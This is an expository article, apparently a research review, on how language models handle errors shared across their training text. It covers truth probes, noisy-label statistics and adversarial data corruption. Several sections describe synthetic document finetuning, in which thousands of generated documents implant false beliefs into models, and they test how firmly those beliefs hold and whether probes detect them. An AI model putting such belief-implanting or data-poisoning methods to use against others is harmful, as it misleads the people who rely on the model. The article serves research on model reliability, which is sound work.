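The simplest version of the added-constant rule is an exception to the main result. Although it is a single consistent rule, the models still favoured the correct answer, with a correct share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. They did not do so with the other consistent rules. This rule corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the derivation correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for why that should matter.

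These models are small and trained mostly on formal mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial ones. Training discounted the unpredictable errors, which a larger collection of independent sources would also average out. Training gave little or no protection against most consistent errors, the kind of error biology texts made in 1955 when they agreed that humans have 48 chromosomes.

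### From simulated authors to common misconceptions

In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson (2022) had already compared trained models with a vote among their sources. They simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a consistent opinion about how to rank some of 200 items, which one can imagine as tennis players ordered by height. Each society wrote 101,000 short texts in an artificial language, and the researchers trained a separate model on each collection.

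When most authors had an opinion on a pair of players and could express it, the model's probability was typically within 10 to 15 percentage points of the proportion who held that opinion. The match was much worse on questions that few authors wrote about. The models were also overconfident, in that their probabilities were generally more extreme than the authors' division of opinion.

Counting votes sentence by sentence can produce contradictions even if every author is consistent. Suppose three authors rank three players as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. A model that matches these proportions gives 67% to each of three statements that cannot all be true. Betz and Richardson suggest that this may partly explain contradictions in real models, such as one that placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris,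 and Paris north of Warsaw. They reduced contradictions in their own models by training them further on text the models had generated. But the simulation had no true ranking behind the authors' opinions, so greater consistency did not mean greater accuracy.

Real people's errors are less evenly distributed. TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) concentrates on the popular ones, with 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. A model that gets better at predicting text also gets better at predicting popular falsehoods. *HalluLens* (2025) recounts that larger models tended to give less truthful answers in the original tests.

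That trend no longer holds on the test. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, report that current models come close to the human baseline on a 2025 version that offers one right and one wrong answer to each question. But they show that a good score requires less knowledge than it seems to. Without seeing the questions, a simple classifier picked out correct answers with 69% accuracy from six features of the wording, such as length, hedging and negation. In earlier work, a small language model trained only on the answer choices reached 83%. Negation helps because the correct answer to a question about a misconception is often that something does not happen. Namjoo and colleagues released a subset of 476 questions with most of these cues removed.

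Models also reject many popular myths when asked about them directly. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) presented four models with 50 myths, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 endorsed 8% of them, Llama 3.3 endorsed 22% and GPT-4o 24%, compared with 63% and 51% in two sets of human results. When the researchers supplied a passage arguing for each myth, Llama 3.3's rate rose to 65%, while Llama 4's fell to 4%.

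A model that rejects these myths may be matching its corpus rather than correcting it. Koopman and Zuccon suggest that the training text may simply have contained more refutations of the myths than endorsements, although the myths are also easy to find online. They could not check, because developers rarely disclose their training data. Their answer key came from a 2009 book that labels all 50 statements myths, and models train on books like it. We therefore cannot tell from a model's low rate of agreement with the myths whether it detects falsehoods or repeats debunkings.

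### Training a model on false documents

Researchers can remove that ambiguity by inventing a claim they know is false. In synthetic document finetuning, a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the claim as true, and another model then trains on them.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, typically with 40,000 false documents and as many ordinary web pages. They implanted 24 falsehoods of varying plausibility, one at a time. Some were invented news, and others were technical claims, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The most blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

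The researchers judged how firmly a model held a claim by whether it used the claim in related tasks, kept to it when challenged, and represented it internally in the same way as true statements. For example, a model trained to say that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models generally applied the false claims in such tasks. Models also kept to most of the claims during a four-turn debate with another model, and when told that they had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. Reasoning for longer had almost no effect, and models seldom reversed an early conclusion.

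Blatant falsehoods were less robust. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The new documents conflicted with everything else the model had learned about gravity, whereas an invented news story conflicted with little. This resembles the difference between a false date in one article and a mistake that a whole field has built upon, where the surrounding text supports the error.

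Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a model to accept any claim placed in a special field of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about up to 10,000 false claims, with each claim placed before its document, and then tested it on new claims. On simple questions, the proportion of answers that used the claim without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after 100 training claims and 86% after 10,000. The acceptance was shallower than in models trained on documents about a single claim, and the model abandoned the claim more often when a user pushed back.

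The researchers also looked for internal signs of disbelief. They took the model's intermediate activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, found which words those activations made more likely, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". The original model produced many of these when the prompt contained a false claim. The trained model produced about as few for a false claim as for a true one. A model trained on documents about one falsehood showed no sign of rejecting it, but still showed signs of rejecting others. The apparent internal sign of falsity therefore depended on which documents the model had read.

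Models trained on one implanted claim also lost much of their ability to tell real entities from invented ones, while the model trained on many claims with prompts kept most of it. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded their model for using a claim without citing the prompt. This raised its scores on several tests, but they warn that it also makes those scores harder to trust, because the training targeted the behavior the tests measure.

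### Truth or common opinion inside the model

A model's activations might distinguish what is true from what people commonly say, even if its answers don't. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as input. To build one kind of probe, they run the model on statements labelled true and false, average the activations for each group, and subtract the false average from the true one, which gives a direction in the space of activations. The probe classifies a new statement as true if its activations lie far enough along that direction.

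In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) explain how prediction alone could produce such a direction. False statements cluster in text. In a collection of news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if errors were independent. A model that detects one false statement can therefore predict the next sentence better by raising the probability that it is also false.

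They built a small version of this situation, in which every training example states two facts. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that works out from the first fact which kind of example it is reading can reduce its average loss on the second by up to

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits, when there are very many possible answers. The saving is one bit if half the examples are correct and 0.08 bits if 99% are. Small transformers learned to separate the two kinds of example even at 99%. But "true" in this experiment means the answer that the training data usually give for a subject. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the truth that probes find in large models in the same way, as consistency with the majority of training examples. A falsehood that nearly every text shared would fall on the true side.

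The labels used to build a probe make this hard to detect. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) points out that researchers need settled, unambiguous facts for their labels, and on such facts truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or believed by most Westerners. A probe that tracked any of these would score just as well. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that probes trained on simple statements carry over to logical combinations and question answering in capable models, but acknowledges that they may not measure truth. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) finds that the signal carries over only between tasks that need similar skills, which is evidence against a single universal marker of truth.

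Probes attracted attention because they sometimes get the right answer when the model's output is wrong. In *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), a probe on GPT-J classified crowd-written factual claims with 71% accuracy, while the model's own answers were right 50% of the time. On general yes-or-no questions, the difference was less than one percentage point. On two of the three datasets, it was rare for the probe to be confidently right while the model was confidently wrong. Most of the probe's advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers. The probe had also learned from many labelled examples, while the model had seen none. When the researchers fine-tuned a smaller model on the same kind of data, its answers beat the probe on two of the three datasets.

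The outputs had a clearer lead in a larger comparison, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026), which computed a truth direction for each of 12 models from 50 labelled questions. For every model on all three tests of ordinary knowledge, the direction was 3 to 26 points less accurate than the model's choice of answer. The direction seems to reflect a decision that the model's output already expresses.

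TruthfulQA, the test on which common opinion and the answer key differ most, was the exception. The direction beat the output on it in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41 points. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the TruthfulQA direction was nearly at right angles to the directions from the knowledge tests, so a probe built on settled facts would not have found it. Finding it required someone to supply labels for misconceptions, so the result is not clear evidence of an internal record of truth that the output ignores.

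A direction computed from the answers alone, without the questions, kept 96% of the accuracy. Some of that accuracy could come from the wording cues that Namjoo and colleagues describe, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, because the answer-only direction also worked on separate true and false statements without further training. For Qwen2.5-14B, one of the larger models, the advantage over the model's output disappeared.

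If a model had private information about its own mistakes, a probe on its activations should predict those mistakes better than a probe on another model's activations. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues) found no such advantage in standard tests, and suggests that models agree on answers so often that one model's activations can substitute for another's. Models trained on overlapping text would also share that text's errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge. One class of false answers has activations that largely overlap with those of correct answers, and standard detectors miss it.

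*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) proposes that probes capture what a model takes to be true, because their readings predict when it will retract an answer. Even if so, a reading is hard to convert into a level of confidence. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a probe score of 0.5 might mean that the model is uncertain, or only that the probe cannot distinguish the cases.

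The implanted falsehoods are a sharper test because the labels contradict the documents the model trained on. Slocum and colleagues first applied an ordinary probe, built from general-knowledge questions. Except for the most blatant falsehoods, it mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. They then trained a new probe on correctly labelled implanted falsehoods, implanted truths and untouched facts, and tested it on topics it had not seen. This probe caught most of the falsehoods, but it missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training data and three of the five dated before. Its successes may partly reflect style, since the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. With correct labels to train on, a probe could detect an error that conflicted with the rest of the model's training, but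 it often missed errors that were consistent with that training.

### Comparing two likelihoods of the same claim

Another method uses only the model's output probabilities. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, compute how probable a claim y is after a prompt that describes factual statements, q₁(y), and after one that describes non-factual statements, q₀(y). Bayes' rule turns the comparison into what they call the contrastive factual posterior,

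P(true | y) = σ(log q₁(y) − log q₀(y) + log(π₁/π₀)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and π₁ and π₀ are the proportions of true and false claims expected in advance. If these are equal and the claim is 100 times likelier after the factual prompt, the posterior is 99%. A rare name in the claim lowers both probabilities and leaves the posterior unchanged, as long as it lowers them by the same factor. In practice the researchers divide each log-probability by the number of tokens, which pulls the result toward 50%. For a ten-token claim, the 99% becomes 61%.

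They prove that the cancellation limits miscalibration. Let s be the standard deviation of the model's errors in each log-probability, and r the correlation between the two errors. If the errors have the same average and spread and the expected proportions are right, the calibration error is at most

(s / 2√2) × √(1 − r).

With s = 1, the bound is 0.35 for unrelated errors and 0.11 for a correlation of 0.9.

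The method had the lowest average calibration error of the ten that the researchers compared on 48,680 true and false statements in eight languages. Its error was 0.115, against 0.129 for the plain probability of the sentence. In English its error was the higher of the two, at 0.158 against 0.123, but it was the best of the ten at ranking true claims above false ones, which it did 78% of the time. Its calibration was best in Hindi and Thai, where it ranked claims correctly only 58% and 60% of the time. Giving every claim about the same probability can produce this combination of good calibration and poor ranking. Answering 50% to everything would give a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better, and the method scored 0.248 in Hindi and 0.231 in English.

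Errors cancel when they affect both probabilities alike, as an unusual word does. When the corpus presents a falsehood as fact, the errors have opposite signs, so subtracting one from the other adds them together. For example, a model trained on the biology of 1955 would make "human cells have 48 chromosomes" too probable after the factual prompt and too improbable after the non-factual one, which would move the posterior further toward certainty in the wrong count. A test using labels from 1955 would have counted this as a success.

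## What can be recovered from mislabelled data

Statisticians have mostly studied cases where the learner knows something about how true labels turn into recorded ones, which is an easier problem than a falsehood that every source shares. Their results show how much the learner must know to recover the truth, and these results are quite different for the best guess and for the right level of confidence.

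### Correcting confidence when the noise rates are known

Suppose a corpus labels each of thousands of medical treatments as effective (1) or ineffective (0). Let r0 be the probability that it labels an ineffective treatment effective, and r1 the probability that it labels an effective one ineffective. The simplest model assumes that these noise rates depend only on whether the treatment works, so an ineffective herb and an ineffective operation are equally likely to be labelled effective.

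Take a group of similar treatments. Let "true" be the share that work and "observed" the share that the corpus records as working. A record of "effective" comes either from an effective treatment and a correct record or from an ineffective treatment and a wrong one, so

observed = (1 − r1) × true + r0 × (1 − true) = r0 + (1 − r0 − r1) × true.

A model trained to its lowest loss on these records has the observed share as its confidence. Anyone who knows both noise rates can turn that into the true share:

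true = (observed − r0) / (1 − r0 − r1).

In the earlier example of a thousand claims, the key marked 150 of the 230 false claims as true and 20 of the 770 true ones as false, so r0 = 0.652 and r1 = 0.026. The formula converts the model's 90% into (0.900 − 0.652) / 0.322 = 0.77, which is the share of claims that are actually true. A developer who had the two rates from another source could make this correction without checking any of the claims.

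The formula corrects for wrong labels but not for missing trials. Among the antidepressant trials that reached the journals, 10 of 25 non-positive trials appeared as positive and no positive trial appeared as negative, so r0 = 0.40 and r1 = 0. The journals presented 81% of these trials as positive, and the formula corrects this to 68%, the true share among published trials. It can't recover the 50% share among all trials, because 27 non-positive trials never reached the journals.

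Knowing the noise rates also helps less in practice than in theory. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) studies a standard method in which a network predicts the true label, the formula converts that into a prediction of the recorded label, and the loss compares the result with the actual record. The paper proves that this method would give perfect calibration to the truth with unlimited data. But when image classifiers were given the exact noise rates and trained for a long time, their accuracy peaked early and then fell to the level of a network with no correction. This happens because each image has only one label, which a large network can memorize. If the record is 1, the loss is −log(r0 + (1 − r0 − r1)q), where q is the network's probability for a true 1, and this is lowest at q = 1. The network therefore becomes certain about every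 image, and its calibration error equals its error rate. The correction applies to averages over many similar cases, which a network does not learn when it memorizes individual records.

### What survives when the rates are unknown

Usually nobody knows the noise rates, but the formula is still a straight line. If r0 + r1 is below 1, the line slopes upward, so groups rank in the same order by observed share as by true share. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, express this with a common measure of ranking, the chance that a randomly chosen 1 scores higher than a randomly chosen 0. Noise shrinks every model's lead over 50% on this measure by the same factor, so the model that ranks best when measured against the recorded labels also ranks best against the true ones.

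Comparisons with the average survive too. Let p be the true share of effective treatments in the whole corpus and m the observed share. Subtracting the formula for the corpus from the formula for one group gives

true = p + (observed − m) / s, where s = 1 − r0 − r1.

If the corpus records a group as effective more often than average, the group really is effective more often than average. How much more often depends on s, which a learner cannot determine from the records. Even a learner that knows p can say only that each true probability's distance from the average is some unknown multiple of the observed distance.

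*Bayes Classifier Cannot Be Learned from Noisy Responses with Unknown Noise Rates* (Bakshi and Maity, 2023) proves a limit on when a learner can identify the best classifier, the rule that picks the most probable class for each case. The learner has unlimited records and knows how common each class really is, but doesn't know the noise rates, which depend only on the true class. Under these conditions, it can identify the best classifier only if there are exactly two classes and they are equally common.

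With two equally common classes, p is 0.5, and changing s stretches or shrinks every probability around 0.5. No case crosses from one side to the other. If p is anything else, cases between p and 0.5 can cross. Bakshi and Maity express the same thing through the cut-off, the observed probability at which the best guess changes:

cut-off = (m + r0 × (2p − 1)) / 2p.

The unknown r0 drops out only when 2p − 1 is zero.

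The simulation used a true share of 0.35 and an observed share of 0.60. Suppose the treatments in such a corpus fall into three groups, and the noise rates are either r0 = 0.40 and r1 = 0.029 or r0 = 0.50 and r1 = 0.214.

| Share of treatments | Observed as effective | True, if r0 = 0.40 and r1 = 0.029 | True, if r0 = 0.50 and r1 = 0.214 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 0.500 | 0.175 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.660 | 0.455 | 0.560 |
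| 21% | 0.786 | 0.675 | 1 |
| All treatments | 0.600 | 0.350 | 0.350 |

Both pairs produce exactly the same records and the same true share overall. But a treatment from the middle group probably does not work under the first pair and probably does under the second. The second pair has half the s of the first, which doubles each group's distance from 0.35 and moves the middle group from 0.455 to 0.56. A larger corpus would make the estimate of 0.66 more precise but would not help decide between 0.455 and 0.56.

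The records still narrow the range of possible true shares here. Noise rates cannot be negative and true shares must lie between 0 and 1, so the middle group's share must be between 0.45 and 0.56 if the learner knows that the overall share is 0.35. Without that knowledge, the range is 0.32 to 0.84.

When the two classes are equally common, the best guess can be recovered but the correct confidence can't. Suppose p is 0.5 and the corpus records a group of treatments as effective 10 percentage points more often than average. Treatments in that group are more likely than not to work, but their true probability of working is 62.5% if s is 0.8 and 100% if s is 0.2.

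With three or more classes, knowing that they are equally common no longer helps. Bakshi and Maity start with noise rates that fit the records and rotate the names of three classes, so that the second becomes the first, the third the second, and the first the third. If the classes are equally common, the rotated version fits just as well but gives different best guesses. A learner could rule out a full rotation by assuming that the correct label is more likely than any particular wrong one. Mixing in a small amount of the rotation would satisfy that assumption and still change the best guess in close cases. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) also concludes that records do not determine the noise rates without further assumptions about their structure.

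### The assumption that labels beat chance

Everything so far has required r0 + r1 to be below 1, which means only that the corpus must be more likely to label a treatment effective if it works than if it doesn't. This is a mild condition numerically, and a corpus can meet it while being wrong most of the time. Suppose 90% of treatments are ineffective, and the corpus labels nine-tenths of those as effective, along with every treatment that works. It is then wrong about 81% of treatments, but every treatment it labels ineffective really is ineffective.

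But it is an assumption about the truth, and the records in the table do not support it. They also fit r0 = 0.80 and r1 = 0.77, again with 35% of treatments effective. Under those rates, s is negative and the ranking reverses. The middle group's true probability drops to about 0.25, and the treatments praised least in the corpus become the most likely to work, at 0.525. If r0 + r1 is exactly 1, the records are unrelated to the truth.

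People usually accept the condition because it seems absurd that a whole literature could be worse than chance, and averaged over all of biology, that is reasonable. But it fails for the human chromosome count in 1955, when biologists affirmed the false claim in the literature and denied the true one, so the noise rates were near 1 in both directions.

### Cases known to be certain

One way to learn the noise rates is to find cases whose true class is certain. If a group of treatments certainly doesn't work, its true share is 0, and the formula reduces to observed = r0. If another group certainly works, observed = 1 − r1. Menon and colleagues show in their 2015 paper that this works without knowing which cases are certain, as long as some of each kind exist. The lowest observed probability is then r0 and the highest is 1 − r1. For the table, this gives r0 = 0.50 and r1 = 0.214, and therefore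 a true share of 0.35.

On real spam-filtering data with labels artificially flipped at rates of 0.4 and 0.2, a classifier using estimated noise rates had an error rate of 10.8%, compared with 10.3% for one using the true rates and 6.5% for one trained on clean labels. On real images of handwritten digits, also with artificially flipped labels, the estimated and true rates worked equally well.

The method relies on an assumption that only outside knowledge can support. If the first pair of rates in the table is the right one, the most extreme groups have true shares of 0.175 and 0.675, and no group is certain. The method would still return the second pair, overestimating the noise and pushing every corrected confidence too far from the average. A learner relying on it would therefore be overconfident exactly when its assumption failed. Arithmetic might provide a language model's certain cases,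 but error rates measured there apply to medicine only if people make mistakes about both in the same way.

### Peer loss

*Peer Loss Functions* (Liu and Guo, 2019) presents a method that does not require estimating the error rates. For each case, it computes the ordinary loss of the model's prediction against the record. It then draws two other cases at random and subtracts the loss from comparing the model's prediction for one with the record of the other. If a model predicts that every treatment is effective, the two losses cancel on average. The total loss falls only when predictions agree with the records more than they would by chance.

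The subtraction cancels the part of the noise that would otherwise favor one class. On average,

peer loss on the records = (1 − r0 − r1) × peer loss on the true labels,

so a model that minimizes the left side minimizes the right side too, and the learner need only know that r0 + r1 is below 1. In tests on a DNA dataset with 40% of the labels flipped in each direction, peer loss reached 82% accuracy, compared with 63% for ordinary training and 75% for a correction that had the true noise rates.

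Bakshi and Maity's theorem still applies. When peer loss counts mistakes, minimizing it minimizes the sum of the two classes' error rates, which gives the best overall classifier only if the classes are equally common. Liu and Guo show that when they aren't, the extra error is at most the difference between the class frequencies, which is 30 points if 35% of treatments work. In the table, peer loss sets the cut-off at the observed average of 0.60, so it classifies the middle group as effective under either pair of noise rates. If the first pair is right, this adds 2.25 percentage points of error, well within that limit. Liu and Guo's weighted version is exact for unequal classes, but the correct weight depends on the noise rates.

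A learner could balance its data only if it knew the true classes, or at least their frequencies. Bakshi and Maity point out that nobody can verify from the records that the classes are equally common. They add that with some standard losses, training can drive peer loss toward minus infinity, and they propose a reweighting that avoids this. Neither method recovers s, so neither turns a best guess into a calibrated probability.

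### Several labels for each item

Collecting more than one label per item is the most powerful of these remedies. The classic version is a model that Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 to estimate how often individual doctors misjudged patients when nobody knew the right answers. In the model, each annotator has their own error rates, and annotators make mistakes independently of one another among items with the same true class. The calculation can start from a majority vote. It estimates each annotator's error rates from the vote, then recomputes the probable answers with more weight on the better annotators, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

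A simplified case shows where the information comes from. Suppose each annotator errs equally often on both classes, and let b be twice the annotator's accuracy minus one, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. For two annotators who err independently,

2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = b₁ × b₂.

Three annotators with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% have b values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. They agree in pairs 74%, 66% and 62% of the time, so the pairwise products of their b values are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Someone who knows only the agreement rates, and not the correct labels, can calculate b₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64 and conclude that the first annotator is right 90% of the time. This requires at least three annotators, because two give only one product for two unknowns. It also requires the assumption that labels beat chance, because b₁ could otherwise be −0.8, which would make the annotators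 right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time.

The number of labels needed per item depends on what we can assume about them. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, treat an item's labels as independent draws from the same distribution. They conclude that the true classes are identifiable, apart from their names, if and only if each item has at least 2C − 1 labels, where C is the number of classes. That means 3 labels for two classes, 19 for ten and 1,999 for a thousand. Earlier work found that three labels are enough for any number of classes if each comes from an informative annotator, one for whom no class's pattern of errors is a combination of the others'. Nguyen and colleagues object that this is hard to ensure when there are many classes.

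Collecting 1,999 labels per image is too expensive, so the method generates extra ones from the labels of similar images. This works well on the benchmarks tested, where neighboring images often have correct labels. But the generated labels add no new observations of the truth, so they would repeat any error common to all the similar images.

### Sources that copy one another

Dawid and Skene's model depends on independent mistakes, and copying breaks it in a way that the labels do not reveal. Suppose source A is right 70% of the time, source B is right 90% of the time, and source C copies A. A and C always agree. A and B agree when both are right (63%) or both are wrong (3%), so 66% of the time, and so do C and B. The same calculation now gives:

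| Source | True accuracy | Accuracy estimated from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100% |
| B | 90% | 66% |
| C (copies A) | 70% | 100% |

The method estimates that the copied source is perfectly accurate and ranks the most accurate source last. No further check on the labels would reveal the error, because three independent sources with the estimated accuracies would produce the same pattern of agreement.

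Copying has an equally large effect on confidence in a single claim. If a claim starts out as likely to be true as false, and ten sources that are each right 90% of the time independently affirm it, the odds in its favor are 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. If nine of those sources copied the tenth, the odds are 9 to 1.

Even a slight suspicion that sources copied each other should limit a learner's confidence in what they agree on. Suppose each source has a 10% error rate, and the learner allows a 5% chance that all of them copied one of their number. Ten unanimous sources then justify about 98.7% confidence, but fifty justify only about 91%, because fifty independent sources would almost never all agree, so their unanimity suggests copying. Past a certain point, more agreement lowers confidence toward the 90% that a single source would justify.

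Sources can also share an error without copying each other, if they use the same method or expect the same result. Treating the biologists' separate counts of 48 chromosomes as independent would have made the wrong number look nearly certain.

### When doubt about a label is a sign of error

Many practical methods clean a dataset by training a model on it and then distrusting the labels to which the model gives low probability. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels*, prove that this can work. They assume two classes, noise that depends only on the true class, and a model close to the observed probabilities. If the model's confidence in a recorded label is below

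(1 − |r1 − r0|) / 2,

the label rarely matches the best guess for that case. With equal noise rates the threshold is 50%, and the further apart the rates are, the lower it falls.

A model's confidence is best suited to detecting random errors. If 95 passages date a treaty to 1712 and five give various other years, a model trained on them will assign those other years low probability, correctly marking them as errors. Zheng and colleagues developed a procedure that replaces a doubtful label with the model's own guess and continues training. When they randomly corrupted the labels of handwritten digits at a noise level of 80%, the procedure raised accuracy from 91% to 98%. On a million clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors, it improved accuracy by less than three percentage points over ordinary training.

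"Correct" in the theorem means the best guess from the case's other features, which is not always the truth. In the table's first scenario, the model's confidence that a top-group treatment is ineffective is 0.21, below the threshold of 0.31, so the procedure would treat any record labelling such a treatment ineffective as suspect. But 91% of those records are right, because the corpus almost never labels an effective treatment ineffective. The procedure's best guess for the group is right, but it discards good evidence about individual treatments.

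When most records share an error, the method can replace correct labels with wrong ones. If someone had run the cleaning procedure on the chromosome literature in 1956, it would have flagged Tjio and Levan's correct count of 46 human chromosomes as a mistake and changed it to 48. Low confidence shows that a label is unusual given the other records, so it is a good sign of error only where those records are mostly right.

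### Noise that varies from case to case

In real data, noise rates rarely depend on the true class alone. For example, people misread blurry X-rays more often than sharp ones. The formula for observed probability still holds if each case x has its own rates, r0(x) and r1(x), but the guarantees built on it weaken. The recorded labels must now be better than chance on every case, as *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires, rather than only overall.

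*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) examines noise in which the chance of a flipped label varies by case but is always below 50% and is the same for both classes. Such noise pulls every probability toward 50% but never past it, so the more likely class stays the same. Cut-offs other than 50% are not preserved, and the ranking of cases can change too. For example, a case with a true probability of 90% and a 40% chance of a flipped label has an observed probability of 58%, while a case with a true probability of 70% and a 5% chance of a flip has 68%, so the less likely case looks more likely. Menon and colleagues can guarantee the ranking only under further conditions, chiefly that the noise is worst for the cases that are hardest to call.

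If noise makes the records favor a wrong answer in some cases, no method can repair the damage from the records alone. Let ε be the share of cases in which the records carry no usable signal about the best answer, as when they favor a wrong one. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) shows that, with two classes, every learning method has an error rate at least ε/2 above the best possible in at least one situation, however much data it gets. With enough data, training as if there were no noise keeps that gap to about ε or less, so ignoring the noise gives close to the best possible guarantee. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion, with a lower bound proportional to the noise level.

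The floor can be low even when many labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues studied a set of photographs in which 40% of the human labels are wrong, and estimated that the wrong answer dominates for no more than 4% of the images. A simple classifier trained on those labels, with no correction for noise, was right 96% of the time. It used features that another network had learned without labels. The result is encouraging for accuracy but offers little reassurance about calibration, because a classifier whose confidence matched the labels would be only about 60% confident in answers that were nearly always right. For a text corpus, the corresponding ε would be the share of questions on which most of the writing is wrong, and nobody can estimate that from the writing alone.

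Repeated labelling is also less effective against this kind of noise. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) compares errors that depend only on the class with errors generated by a language model, running each process ten times. The class-based errors were spread evenly across the items in a class, while the language model's errors fell repeatedly on the same items. A second or third label from such a source mostly repeats the first one's mistakes. Models trained on noise that varied by item still tended to be less certain about the items mislabelled most often, so low confidence was of some use as a warning.

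Recent methods recover more by making more assumptions. *MIND* (2026) accepts that noise rates are not identifiable if they vary freely from case to case, and proposes that a limited set of error patterns generates them, with each case's features determining the mix. It also needs the equivalent of cases known to be certain, which it looks for in the network's internal representation of the data. Whether real errors have this structure depends on the people and processes that made the labels, and the structure is least plausible where somebody has chosen the errors to mislead.

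## Deliberately corrupted data and the value of a few checked answers

A learner can guarantee less when someone plants errors deliberately, because that person can choose which cases to corrupt. When labels flip at random, a learner can reach any desired accuracy as long as the noise rate is below one half. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) recounts that when an adversary corrupts the data, the share of corrupted data determines a minimum error that collecting more data does not lower.

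### How an adversary makes two truths look the same

In the standard model, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in 1985, each example the learner receives is genuine with probability 1 − β. With probability β, the adversary supplies any example it likes, knowing the truth, the learner's method and everything the learner has seen so far. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, prove that no method of giving yes-or-no answers can reliably keep its error below e once β reaches

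e / (1 + e).

For e = 0.1 the limit is 1/11, or about 9%. It holds for any amount of data and any amount of computing power.

The proof constructs two possible truths that produce identical data. Suppose that drug V works, drug X does not, and exactly one of drugs A and B works. The learner receives reports of drugs that don't work and 1,100 reports of drugs that do, 100 of which come from the adversary.

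| Subject of the report | If A works and B doesn't | If B works and A doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| V | 900 genuine | 900 genuine |
| A | 100 genuine | 100 planted |
| B | 100 planted | 100 genuine |

In both cases, the learner receives 900 reports about X, 100 about A and 100 about B. The adversary produces the same counts among the reports of failure. A learner that picks the wrong drug gets 10% of the genuine cases of each kind wrong, and a larger sample would have the same proportions. The formula comes from setting the share of planted reports about one drug equal to the share of genuine reports about the other, which gives β = (1 − β)e. An adversary with a larger share can create the same balance by sometimes supplying genuine examples.

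The tolerable share of corrupted data is often lower if the learner sees only reports of success, as a reader of some journals might. For rules that require a combination of features from a list of n, Kearns and Li give an upper limit of e/(n − 1), which is 1% when e = 0.1 and n = 11.

The limit assumes that the learner must answer yes or no. If it instead gives both A and B a 50% chance of working, and we count each such answer as half a mistake, its error is 5% whichever drug works. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that, in general, the best achievable error is β/(1 − β) for yes-or-no answers and half that for probabilities. The paper also shows how to build a learner that achieves this lower error from a predictor that is calibrated to the corrupted data and whose errors are unrelated to any of the candidate rules. Calibration to a corpus therefore has some value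 even when an adversary wrote part of it, because a confidence of 50% correctly marks the drugs in dispute. But nothing in the corpus could justify more confidence in the drug that works.

A stronger adversary looks through a genuine sample and chooses which examples to replace. The lowest achievable error is then 2β for yes-or-no answers and 1.5β for probabilities, or about 18% and 14% when β is 1/11. The error falls to β, about 9%, if the learner knows how often each kind of case occurs. It can learn those frequencies from a collection of trustworthy cases, even if nobody has labelled them.

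### When most of the data are bad

Under Kearns and Li's formula, a malicious share of one third allows an error of 50%, no better than tossing a coin. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) show in *Learning from Untrusted Data* that a learner can still recover something when most of the data are bad, if it may return a short list of answers with a guarantee that at least one is close to the truth. This is called list-decodable learning.

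Suppose 1,000 people report the position of a sunken ship, and their reports form five equal clusters, far apart on the map. The learner knows only that at least 200 of the reports are honest measurements. Any of the clusters could be the honest one, so asking for a single position makes no sense, as *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) points out. The learner can instead return all five centers, one of which is near the ship.

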